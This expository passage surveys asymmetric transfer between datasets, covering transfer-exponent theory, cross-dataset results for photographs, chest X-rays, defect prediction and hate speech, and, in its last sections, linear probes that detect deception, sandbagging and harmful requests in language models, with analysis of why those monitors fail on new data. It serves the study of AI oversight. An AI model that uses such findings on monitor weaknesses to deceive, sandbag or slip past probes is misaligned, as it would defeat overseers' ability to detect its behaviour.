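Neither actual error exceeds its bound, but the bounds are too loose to show which direction has the larger error. A is the easier dataset and, because of colour, also the worse source. Real data can show a similar pattern. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five sets of chest X-rays and found that those with more clearly separated classes made better targets and worse sources.

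The bound can also fail to distinguish the two directions when the labelling rule is identical in both datasets. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) places points on a circle and divides them by a straight line through the centre. The line is always within 45 degrees of vertical, but the learner does not know its exact angle. One dataset covers the top and bottom of the circle, where the line crosses, and the other covers the left and right sides. The divergence between them is the same in both directions. With unlimited examples from the top and bottom, a learner can work out the angle and label the sides without error. But examples from the sides fit every possible angle, so even the best learner trained on them has an average error of 25% on the top and bottom.

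### Transfer exponents

The circle example needs a measure that changes when source and target change places. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, propose one that starts from excess error, which is a classifier's error minus the lowest error that any classifier in H can reach on the same data. Write E_P(h) for the excess error of h on the source P, and E_Q(h) for its excess error on the target Q. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent from P to Q if there is a constant C such that every classifier h in H satisfies

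C · E_P(h) ≥ E_Q(h)^ρ

The target excess error, E_Q(h), is at most (C · E_P(h))^(1/ρ), where E_P(h) is the source excess error. Halving the source excess error halves this limit when ρ is 1, but when ρ is 3, the source excess error must fall by a factor of eight to halve the limit. Transfer is therefore easier when the exponent ρ is smaller, and the exponent from P to Q can differ from the one from Q to P.

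In their main example of asymmetry, each input is a single number, and a classifier assigns one label above a threshold and the other below it. The correct threshold is 0 in both datasets, and the labels have no noise. Q is spread evenly over an interval around 0. P is also spread evenly below 0, but above 0 its density at t is proportional to t^(γ−1) for some γ ≥ 1. If γ is greater than 1, P has very few examples just above the threshold.

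A classifier with a threshold at t > 0 mislabels everything between 0 and t. Its error is proportional to t in Q and to t^γ in P. Suppose γ = 3 and, for simplicity, the errors equal t in Q and t³ in P. A classifier trained on P with an error of 0.1% may have its threshold as far out as 0.1, where its error on Q would be 10%. If a classifier trained on Q has the same 0.1% error there, its threshold is no further out than 0.001, where its error on P would be one in a billion. Thresholds below 0 cause errors at proportional rates in the two datasets, so they favour neither direction. The smallest exponent is γ from P to Q and 1 from Q to P.

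This asymmetry comes from where the data lie. Q has many examples close to the boundary on both sides, while P has few on one side. The predictive feature is the same in both datasets, since whether the input is above or below 0 predicts the label perfectly in each. Classifiers can therefore transfer much better in one direction than the other even when two datasets have identical predictive features.

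More source data helps with this kind of asymmetry. As a classifier is trained on more examples from P, its threshold and its error on Q both approach 0, though slowly. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) expresses this as an effective sample size, where n source examples are equivalent to about n^(1/ρ) target examples, up to constant factors. At ρ = 3, a million source examples are equivalent to roughly a hundred target examples.

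In the colour and shape example, by contrast, the loss would remain however large A became, because the best rule for A is not the best rule for B. For such cases, Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory adds a separate term, the excess error of the source's best classifier on the target. Following colour in B gives an error of 0.50 where 0.20 is possible, an excess of 0.30. Following shape in A gives 0.20 where 0.05 is possible, an excess of 0.15. These are the target-referenced drops computed earlier. In principle, a researcher could separate the two causes by enlarging the source dataset. A gap caused only by sparse data near the boundary should shrink towards zero, while a gap caused by different best rules should level off.

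The exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. If P has unusually many examples near the boundary, a classifier trained on P locates the threshold more accurately than one trained on the same number of examples from Q. The target-referenced drop can then be negative. It can also be negative when the source has cleaner labels than the target, as when a classifier is trained on laboratory data and tested on noisy field data.

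The exponent also avoids some cases where symmetric divergences wrongly suggest that transfer is hard. For example, suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 2, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold is ½ in both. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the target error is exactly twice the source error, so transfer is easy and the exponent is 1. Yet a divergence of the older kind equals ¼, so a bound that includes it cannot guarantee a target error below 25%, even with unlimited source data.

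But an exponent describes only how quickly target error falls as source error falls, not how much error remains when target error does not fall to zero. In another example from Dong and colleagues, the target is uniform between −1 and 1, and the true threshold may be anywhere in that range. One possible source has no data between −1 and 1, and another has none between −½ and ½. With either source, some thresholds that fit the source perfectly are wrong on the target, so the exponent is infinite in the hardest case for both. Yet the best achievable average target error is 25% with the first source and about 6% with the second. Dong and colleagues propose measuring the remaining uncertainty about the target's labels directly, by averaging over the classifiers that still fit the source, but this requires assumptions about which classifiers were likely to begin with.

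*Help Me Help You* (2024) extends the approach with "moduli of transfer", which also relate error on the source to error on the target. According to the paper, they do not cover every way two datasets can be related.

### Localized discrepancy

Zhang and colleagues keep the form of the Ben-David bound but change its divergence in two ways. They consider only classifiers that do well on the source, and they drop the absolute value. For a chosen error limit r, let H_r be the set of classifiers in H whose source error is at most r. The localized discrepancy from P to Q is then

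disc_r(P, Q) = max [Pr_Q(h ≠ h′) − Pr_P(h ≠ h′)]

over all pairs h and h′ in H_r. It asks how much more two good source classifiers can disagree on the target than they do on the source. Classifiers that no sensible learner would choose after seeing the source no longer inflate the answer.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a narrow dataset, uniform between ½ − ε and ½ + ε, and a wide one, uniform between 0 and 1. The correct threshold is ½ in both. The older divergence is 1 − 2ε in either direction, out of a maximum of 1. The localized discrepancy is 0 from narrow to wide for any r below ¼, but r(1/ε − 2) from wide to narrow for r up to ε.

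With ε = 0.05 and r = 0.02, the older divergence is 0.90 in both directions, while the localized divergence is 0 from narrow to wide and 0.36 from wide to narrow. This asymmetry again comes from where the data lie. A classifier with a 2% error on the wide dataset may have its threshold 0.02 away from the right place, which would mislabel 20% of the narrow dataset because that dataset is only 0.1 across. If a classifier has a 2% error on the narrow dataset, its threshold is within 0.002 of the right place, so it mislabels at most 0.2% of the wide one.

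Localizing can also help when the predictive features differ, but this depends on the class of classifiers. The bound with the localized term requires r, the limit on source error, to be greater than λ, which is 0.40 in the colour and shape example. With r = 0.45 and the four simple rules used above, both colour and shape meet this limit on A, and the discrepancy from A to B is still 0.27. On B only shape meets it, so there are no two different rules to compare and the discrepancy from B to A is 0. The bounds become 0.72 from A to B and 0.60 from B to A, which is the right order. If H also includes linear rules with a constant term, such as "+1 only if the object is both round and blue", the discrepancy returns to 0.27 in both directions and the order is wrong again. When λ is large, the limit on source error has to be so loose that it excludes few classifiers.

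### Reusing learned features

Some research on transfer appears to find the opposite of the colour and shape example, with the dataset that has more features making the better source. Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, built artificial datasets in which they could control exactly which features were shared. They make each input from L hidden random numbers **c**, a matrix **F** of generative features and a rule that replaces negative values with zero. The label depends on the same hidden numbers through a set of weights **θ**:

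**x** = max(0, **cF**/√L)  and  y = sign(**c** · **θ**/√L)

The researchers make one dataset richer than the other by giving it extra rows in **F** and extra entries in **θ**. Apart from any noise they add, the simpler dataset's generative features are then a subset of the richer dataset's.

Gerace and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the source, kept its first layer, and retrained only the last layer on labelled examples from the target. In one experiment, the richer dataset had 400 generative features and the simpler one had 100. When target examples were scarce, reusing the first layer from the richer dataset improved accuracy on the simpler one by more than 10%, compared with networks that did not reuse it. Reusing the first layer from the simpler dataset improved accuracy on the richer one by about 5%. They found similar gains, about 10% and 5%, with real images of handwritten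 letters, where one dataset contained every letter and the other only some of them.

The number of shared features cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions. The researchers varied the sizes of the two datasets' feature sets while holding their sum at 500, and the gain was consistently smaller when the target had the larger set. They attribute this to features that the target needs but the network had no chance to learn.

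These experiments measure how well learned features can be reused, whereas a transfer matrix measures how a classifier performs without retraining. Retraining the last layer removes most of the harm from features that are useful only in the source, because the new layer can give them little weight, but it cannot add features that the first layer lacks. The direction of the asymmetry can therefore reverse. If a network trained on A represents both colour and shape, retraining its last layer on B would let it use shape and score 80%. A network trained on B that represents only shape would still score 80% on A, however many labelled examples were used to retrain its last layer. But if colour masked shape so completely in A that the first layer never learned to represent shape, retraining the last layer on B would not recover it.

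## What have cross-dataset tests found in images, text and software?

Researchers have tested how well classifiers trained on one dataset work on another, using datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, software defects and hate speech. Few of these studies included the further experiment needed to show which features cause a drop in performance.

### Photographs

Much of this work goes back to Torralba and Efros (2011). In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, they complained that almost nobody in object recognition tested a model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. They first trained a linear classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. On pictures cropped to show only a car, a classifier picked the right collection out of five 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show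 cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet tended to show racing cars. However, features that identify a collection don't necessarily predict the labels within it, so these results alone could not show that classifiers would transfer badly.

Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on each of six collections to find pictures containing a car, using 500 positive and 2,000 negative examples per collection. They then tested every classifier on all six. The scores are average precision, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that contain a car, and average precision summarises it over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 5%.

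| Trained on | Percentage drop | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 30% | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 28% | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 7% | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 40% | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 73% | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
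| MSRC | 61% | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

The average home score is 53.4, and the average score on other collections is 27.5. The percentage drop is the home score minus the average score on the other five collections, divided by the home score. It is a relative form of the source-referenced drop, so an easy home test makes it larger. For example, the PASCAL-trained classifier averaged 29.7 on the four collections that were new to both it and the Caltech-101-trained classifier, which averaged 28.5, yet their percentage drops are 7% and 73%. From Caltech-101 to PASCAL, the source-referenced drop is 77.4 points and the target-referenced drop is 15.7. From PASCAL to Caltech-101, the drops are −9.0 and 52.7.

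Torralba and Efros wrote that Caltech-101 "should have been retired long ago". Their results for a harder task, drawing a box around each car, support this better. The detector trained on Caltech-101 averaged 24.9 on the same four collections, while the one trained on PASCAL averaged 60.7.

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, objected that a 75% drop from a score of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from a score of 25. They proposed a cross-dataset measure instead:

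CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − O)/100))

where S is the home score and O is the average score on the other datasets. A value of 0.5 means no drop. Tommasi and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but S − O cannot go beyond 100 in either direction, so CD can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73. It also rises and falls with S − O, so it ranks results exactly as the plain source-referenced drop would, and an easy home test still inflates it.

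The percentage drop and CD can disagree. When Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise cows, average precision fell from 29.8 to about 2.2 for training on ETH80 and from about 52.6 to 9.5 for training on MSRCORID. The percentage drop is larger for ETH80 (93% against 82%), but CD is larger for MSRCORID (0.61 against 0.57). They also replaced hand-designed image features with the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. For a classifier of 40 kinds of object trained on Caltech-256, this reduced the percentage drop from 51.5% to 47.9% but raised CD from 0.53 to 0.58. The classifier's average accuracy on the other datasets tripled, from about 12% to 38%, but neither measure shows this.

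Torralba and Efros suggested four possible causes of poor performance across datasets: which kinds of image collectors select, how photographers frame objects, how labellers define a category, and which images make up the "negative set", which represents everything outside the category. They tested only the last, by evaluating each car detector on positive images from its own dataset and negative images from all six. Average precision fell by 16% to 20% for detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, did not change for Caltech-101, and rose for ImageNet.

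Tommasi and colleagues ran the converse test for cows, taking all the negative test images from the training collection. With the network's activations as features, the percentage drop shrank from 78% to 41% for MSRCORID and from 60% to 32% for SUN, but only from 92% to 88% for ETH80, a set of laboratory photographs. Unfamiliar negatives therefore accounted for nearly half of the drop in two collections and almost none of it in the third. Both experiments show that part of the problem comes from the negative images, but they do not show which visual features mislead the classifier.

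### Narrow and general collections

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, asked whether a dataset's breadth predicts how well it transfers. They trained the same detector on two general collections of everyday scenes, COCO and Objects365, and on two narrow collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100k. They scored only the classes that the training and test datasets shared, using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct only if it has the right label and a well-placed box.

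| Trained on | COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.046 | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Objects365 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100k | 0.019 | 0.102 | 0.275 | 0.298 |

Detectors trained on a narrow collection averaged 0.039 on the general ones, while those trained on a general collection averaged 0.177 on the narrow ones. Both the source-referenced and target-referenced drops are also larger, on average, from narrow to general. The two driving collections fit this pattern. The detector trained on BDD100k, which includes night, rain and snow, scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, while the one trained on Cityscapes scored 0.025 on BDD100k. According to the abstract and the labels on the results table, transfer from narrow to general is the worst case, but in their discussion the researchers read the table the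 other way round and conclude the opposite.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether the detectors failed because they found the right objects but used the wrong names. They converted each predicted label to the target label closest in meaning and scored the detectors again. Every cross-dataset score rose, but by just 0.012 to 0.036, and the detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on COCO still scored only 0.030. The researchers infer from the remaining drop that differences in appearance, viewpoint and context also caused failures. They do not report training every detector on the same number of images, so those trained on the narrow collections may have failed partly because they had fewer examples.

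### Chest X-rays

The clearest evidence about a particular feature comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They also tested each version on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The AUROCs were:

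| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

As with the glaucoma photographs, which direction is worse depends on the baseline. Compared with the model's score on the dataset it was trained on, the drop is 0.055 from NIH to Mount Sinai and 0.085 in reverse. Compared with the score of a model trained on the target dataset, the drops are 0.107 and 0.033. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

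On a test set that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, the network trained on both scored 0.931, far above its score on either hospital alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same test set. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources.

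Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used this by building five training sets that differed in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In the table below, the second column can be calculated from the pneumonia rates alone, and the last two columns are the researchers' measurements.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network on both hospitals | Network on Indiana |
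|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted disease, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana. Since the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease, this is good evidence that the network relied on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. It is less certain that this reliance made the network worse in Indiana, because the uncertainty ranges for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

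It is also unclear which signs the pneumonia network used. Zech and colleagues mapped what the hospital-recognising network responded to and saw that it picked out the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but nobody showed that the pneumonia network used them. The hospital-recognising network could also work without the markers, since on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

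Hospital identity cannot explain the drops between NIH and Mount Sinai for the networks trained on one hospital, because it is constant within a single hospital's data and so predicts nothing there. Those networks could have used other signs, such as the department an X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in X-rays from the wards than in those from the emergency department (41.1% versus 32.8%), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell their images apart without error. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully determine what else made the networks specific to a hospital, and differences in labelling may also have contributed.

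Two datasets can look interchangeable in a transfer matrix even though models trained on them make systematically different predictions. *Beyond Structured Attributes* (Hoebel, Fernando and Lotter, 2024) compared models trained on two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Each group of models generally did better on its own collection, but how much better varied from image to image. The researchers could infer this variation from the images well above chance, even for diseases where the overall gap was small. Simple image statistics and the patient's position and sex did not fully explain it, and the pattern differed by disease.

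### Software defects

In software datasets, the features are recorded columns with known meanings, so the ones responsible for a classifier's failure on another dataset should be easier to find than in images. Developers train models on a project's history to predict which parts of its code contain defects. A new project has no history, so its developers may want to use a model trained on another project. Zimmermann's *Cross-project defect prediction* presents an experiment that he and four colleagues published in 2009. They took 28 datasets from 12 software systems and tested all 622 valid training-test pairs. The models used measures such as the share of lines added or deleted, the complexity of the code, and the number of bugs found before release, all relative to the amount of code or activity.

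Only 21 of the 622 predictions (3.4%) counted as successes, meaning that their precision, recall and accuracy all exceeded 0.75. That threshold is high even for models trained and tested on the same project. Zimmermann lists six such models from an earlier study, and only two exceeded 0.75 on both precision and recall. The 3.4% therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost by changing projects.

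The best-known result concerns two web browsers:

| Source → target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox → Internet Explorer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Internet Explorer → Firefox | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The model trained on Internet Explorer missed 96% of Firefox's defective components, but it may still have ranked them above the sound ones. If Firefox generally had lower values on the measures that the model associated with defects, nearly all Firefox components would fall below the cut-off, much as the all-red objects in the earlier example all fell above it. Precision and recall at one cut-off are not enough to tell this apart from a real change in which features predict defects.

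Zimmermann and colleagues ran 375 statistical tests to see whether the projects' characteristics explained the results. Predictions between projects in the same domain, such as two browsers, had higher accuracy but no significant change in precision or recall. Precision and recall were both higher when the test project had more pre-release bugs for its size than the training project. The tests did not examine how each measure relates to defects within a project. Computing how well each measure predicts defects in Firefox and in Internet Explorer would directly test whether differing predictive features explain the failures. Zimmermann and colleagues left for future work whether a model trained on Internet Explorer could predict Firefox's defects with a different set of measures.

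In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) replicated 24 approaches from 2008 to 2015 and found that they still seldom reached 0.75 on all three measures.

### Hate speech

Hate-speech datasets differ in their targets, definitions and wording. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested detectors from earlier papers on one another's data. One dataset contains personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Of the three Twitter datasets, one separates hate speech from merely offensive and ordinary tweets, one covers racism and sexism, and a small one covers hatred of refugees and Muslims. The Wikipedia detector is a logistic regression, and the others are neural networks that share one design. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes.

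| Trained on | Wikipedia attacks | Hate vs offensive | Racism and sexism | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hate vs offensive | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Racism and sexism | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The difference in design probably explains little, because four designs did about equally well when Gröndahl and colleagues retrained them on each dataset. The scores on Wikipedia are far below the roughly 0.47 that a detector would get by calling every comment ordinary. A detector can score 0.14 or less only if it labels more than four-fifths of the ordinary comments as attacks.

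Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the datasets share too few words, or that different kinds of hate have different markers, but they did not test either idea on these scores. They did trace one good score to a feature unrelated to hate. When they gave the detectors tweets that were offensive but not hateful, most detectors labelled the majority hateful, but the one trained on the small refugee dataset correctly labelled 89% as not hateful. Over 40% of the words in a typical tweet were missing from that detector's vocabulary. It replaced each of them with a single "unknown" symbol, which it had learned to associate with harmless text.

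Later work examined transfer between languages. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained a language model, LLaMA-3-8B, separately on hate-speech data in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. They used about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 other examples per language where they could, though some languages had far fewer. They repeated the experiment with two smaller models, Gemma-3 and Gemma-4. The Gemma-4 scores for eight of the languages, again as average F1 but in percent, were:

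| Trained on | Urdu | Hindi | Bengali | Arabic | Persian | Indonesian | Malay | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 88 | 84 | 80 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 55 | 53 |
| Hindi | 71 | 84 | 71 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 43 | 51 |
| Bengali | 73 | 71 | 78 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 43 | 51 |
| Arabic | 69 | 55 | 35 | 93 | 75 | 81 | 65 | 57 |
| Persian | 70 | 69 | 43 | 70 | 82 | 71 | 57 | 51 |
| Indonesian | 45 | 57 | 57 | 53 | 75 | 84 | 79 | 53 |
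| Malay | 39 | 45 | 51 | 49 | 56 | 69 | 79 | 45 |
| English | 56 | 64 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 51 | 97 |

On a balanced test set, random guessing scores about 50 and giving every example the same label scores 33. Some pairs of training and test languages do no better than that, but the Urdu-trained model matches the Hindi-trained model on Hindi and slightly beats the Bengali-trained model on Bengali.

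Bokaei and colleagues compared the scores for all 182 pairs of different languages in the LLaMA matrix with three properties of each pair. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with similarity between the languages, 0.35 with overlap in collection dates, and −0.19 with difference in dataset size. These properties are hard to separate. For example, the English, French, Spanish and German datasets transfer well to one another, but they are also similar in size, cover the same years and mostly come from compilations by the same team.

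None of the three properties can explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other, because each has the same value in both directions. For example, the Arabic and Indonesian datasets each have about 4,500 hateful training examples, and both come from Twitter and date from 2018 or earlier. Yet Gemma-4 scored 81 on the Indonesian dataset after training on the Arabic one, and only 53 in the reverse direction. The scores for Gemma-3 were 79 and 49.

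Transfer from Malay to Indonesian was weaker than the reverse, which Bokaei and colleagues attribute to the small number of hateful examples in Malay (1,701). This may be right, but Persian has only 1,002, and the Gemma-4 model trained on it still scored 71 on Indonesian and 70 on Arabic. Some asymmetries also depend on the model. With LLaMA, transfer from Turkish to Persian scored 66 and the reverse 48, but with the Gemma models the scores in the two directions were within two points of each other.

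Platform also explains little about which datasets transfer well, though the researchers judged this only by eye. Most of the datasets come wholly or partly from Twitter, including many that transfer badly to each other, while Korean and Chinese transfer well despite coming from different platforms. Differences in date also fail to explain some results. The Persian tweets are from 2020 to 2022 and the Arabic ones from 2016 to 2018, but the LLaMA model trained on Arabic scored 80 on Persian, the same as the one trained on Persian.

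Adding data from other languages sometimes lowered scores. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one LLaMA model on 2,000 examples from every language, its score on Persian fell from 80 to 67, although it saw almost as much Persian as before. A model trained only on Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian scored 83 on Persian. They report similar gains for Hindi and Bengali from training on related languages, but they measure those gains against home scores of 80 and 70. Their main results give the home scores as 85 and 79, which would turn both gains into losses.

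The researchers looked for the features behind these patterns by reading examples that only one of two models had classified correctly. The Urdu data contain many explicit slurs and direct attacks, and the Urdu-trained model caught similar posts in Hindi and Bengali. It often missed sarcasm in Bengali that the Bengali-trained model recognised. Explicit hate transferred better than hate that depends on local history or idiom, including between unrelated languages. The researchers also suggest that shared culture helps some pairs, such as Indonesian and Persian, but present this as a hypothesis because they did not measure culture or alter any of the features they describe.

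## Do probes on language models fail in the same way?

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list at every layer. To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations **h** at a chosen layer, usually at the last token or averaged over the response. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probe estimates the probability of the label 1 as

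σ(**w** · (**h** − **μ**)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here **μ** is the average activation over the training set and **w** is the list of weights that training adjusts. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a text by how far its activation lies along that direction.

People name probes after their labels, such as "truth probes" or "deception probes". But as with competing text features, a probe trained to detect lies may rely on a stronger feature that coincides with lying in its training set. It can then fail on a second dataset, as any other classifier would.

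### Deception probes

Some of the best results for detecting deception come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its paper *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on responses from Llama-3.3-70B. In 2026, a researcher applied the same method to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets. In the roleplaying dataset, the model has an opportunity to lie in a simple scenario. In the insider-trading dataset, it acts as a trader and either admits or conceals using inside information. In the sandbagging dataset, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave six cross-dataset scores per model and 30 in all.

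The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across datasets. Probes did worst when trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging, where the five scores ranged from 0.157 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 for Gemma-2-9B. The mean of the other 25 cross-dataset scores is about 0.52.

A missing feature would normally leave the AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.157 means the probe scored the honest response above the deceptive one in about 84% of pairs, so its scores separated the two fairly well but in the wrong direction. Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do this would require labelled sandbagging examples. The standard errors were at most 0.016, too small for the choice of test examples to explain the result.

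Luck in the choice of direction is harder to rule out. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 even in the smallest model, so the two classes are very easy to tell apart. An arbitrary direction might partly line up with that large difference and score far above or below 0.5. By chance alone, five independent models would all score on the same side of 0.5 once in 16 times, and these five were not independent because they all processed the same text. A reversed feature common to all five is the most likely explanation, but the researcher did not isolate one. The roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about style or format.

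These scores do not contradict Apollo's. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data for Apollo's probe as factual claims, so its high scores on deception scenarios also come from transfer, but from different training data. The 70B model had also written the responses, whereas the small models only read them. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of mismatch ("off-policy" data are responses that the monitored model would not have produced itself). Of the eight behaviours probed, deception had the largest fall in AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

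### Early and middle layers

The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran the same transfer, from roleplaying to sandbagging, on Llama-3.1-8B and got 0.606 instead of 0.157. They used layer 15 of 32, while the test of five models used a layer 27.5% of the way through, around layer 9. The two experiments also kept different numbers of examples, so the layer may not account for the whole difference.

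Poulis and colleagues found a reversal in the same model at a similar depth and traced its cause. They trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on plain statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. A feature like "this city and this country belong together" would produce this reversal, because it is present in plain statements that are true and negated statements that are false. At layer 7, a direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement accounted for about 10%. The two shares were equal at layer 12. In the middle layers the general direction was the stronger of the two, and probes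 trained there also worked on negated statements.

This does not explain the 0.157, because sandbagging is not negation, but it does make an early layer a risky place to look for an abstract concept. However, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found cross-dataset AUROCs as low as 0.147 and attributed them to the geometry of the model's representations rather than to a mismatch of layers.

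Even at layer 15, the roleplaying probe transferred poorly to sandbagging, although the activations contained enough information to detect it. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the roleplaying data varied most. A probe trained on sandbagging within those directions scored 0.869. They then used labelled sandbagging examples to select about 14 of the 100 directions, and a probe trained on those using only roleplaying data still scored about 0.83 on sandbagging. A probe restricted to the directions that the roleplaying probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than one using the full activations. The roleplaying probe had learned real differences between honest and deceptive roleplaying, but most of them were not shared by sandbagging.

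### Phrasing instead of harm

Few studies identify what a failed probe had learned. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, and examines probes that flag harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training collections, but they caught fewer than half of the requests in two other collections, and sometimes almost none. Those two collections contain only harmful requests, so the low figures could come either from a badly placed cut-off or from scores that don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

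In follow-up experiments, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence pattern. The probes still flagged most of the requests, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When the researchers reworded some of these innocent requests, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The probes had learned the phrasing and some of the vocabulary of their training data, and these features predict harm only in datasets written in the same way.

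### Sparse autoencoder features

Raw activations mix many features together, and a probe may fail because it cannot pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to do this in advance. It converts the activations **h** into a much longer list **z**, and then reconstructs **h** from that list:

**z** = f(**Wh** + **b**)  and  **ĥ** = **Vz** + **c**

The function f sets small values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error |**h** − **ĥ**|² while keeping nearly all of **z** at zero for any one input. Each entry of **z** is a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as mentions of living rooms. Because this training uses no labels, the features might be less tied to a particular labelled dataset than a probe's direction is.

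Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this hope on answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma 2 and an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, they searched for the single features that best predicted answerability and trained ordinary probes on the same examples. On SQuAD, the probes were right about 90% of the time and the best features about 80%.

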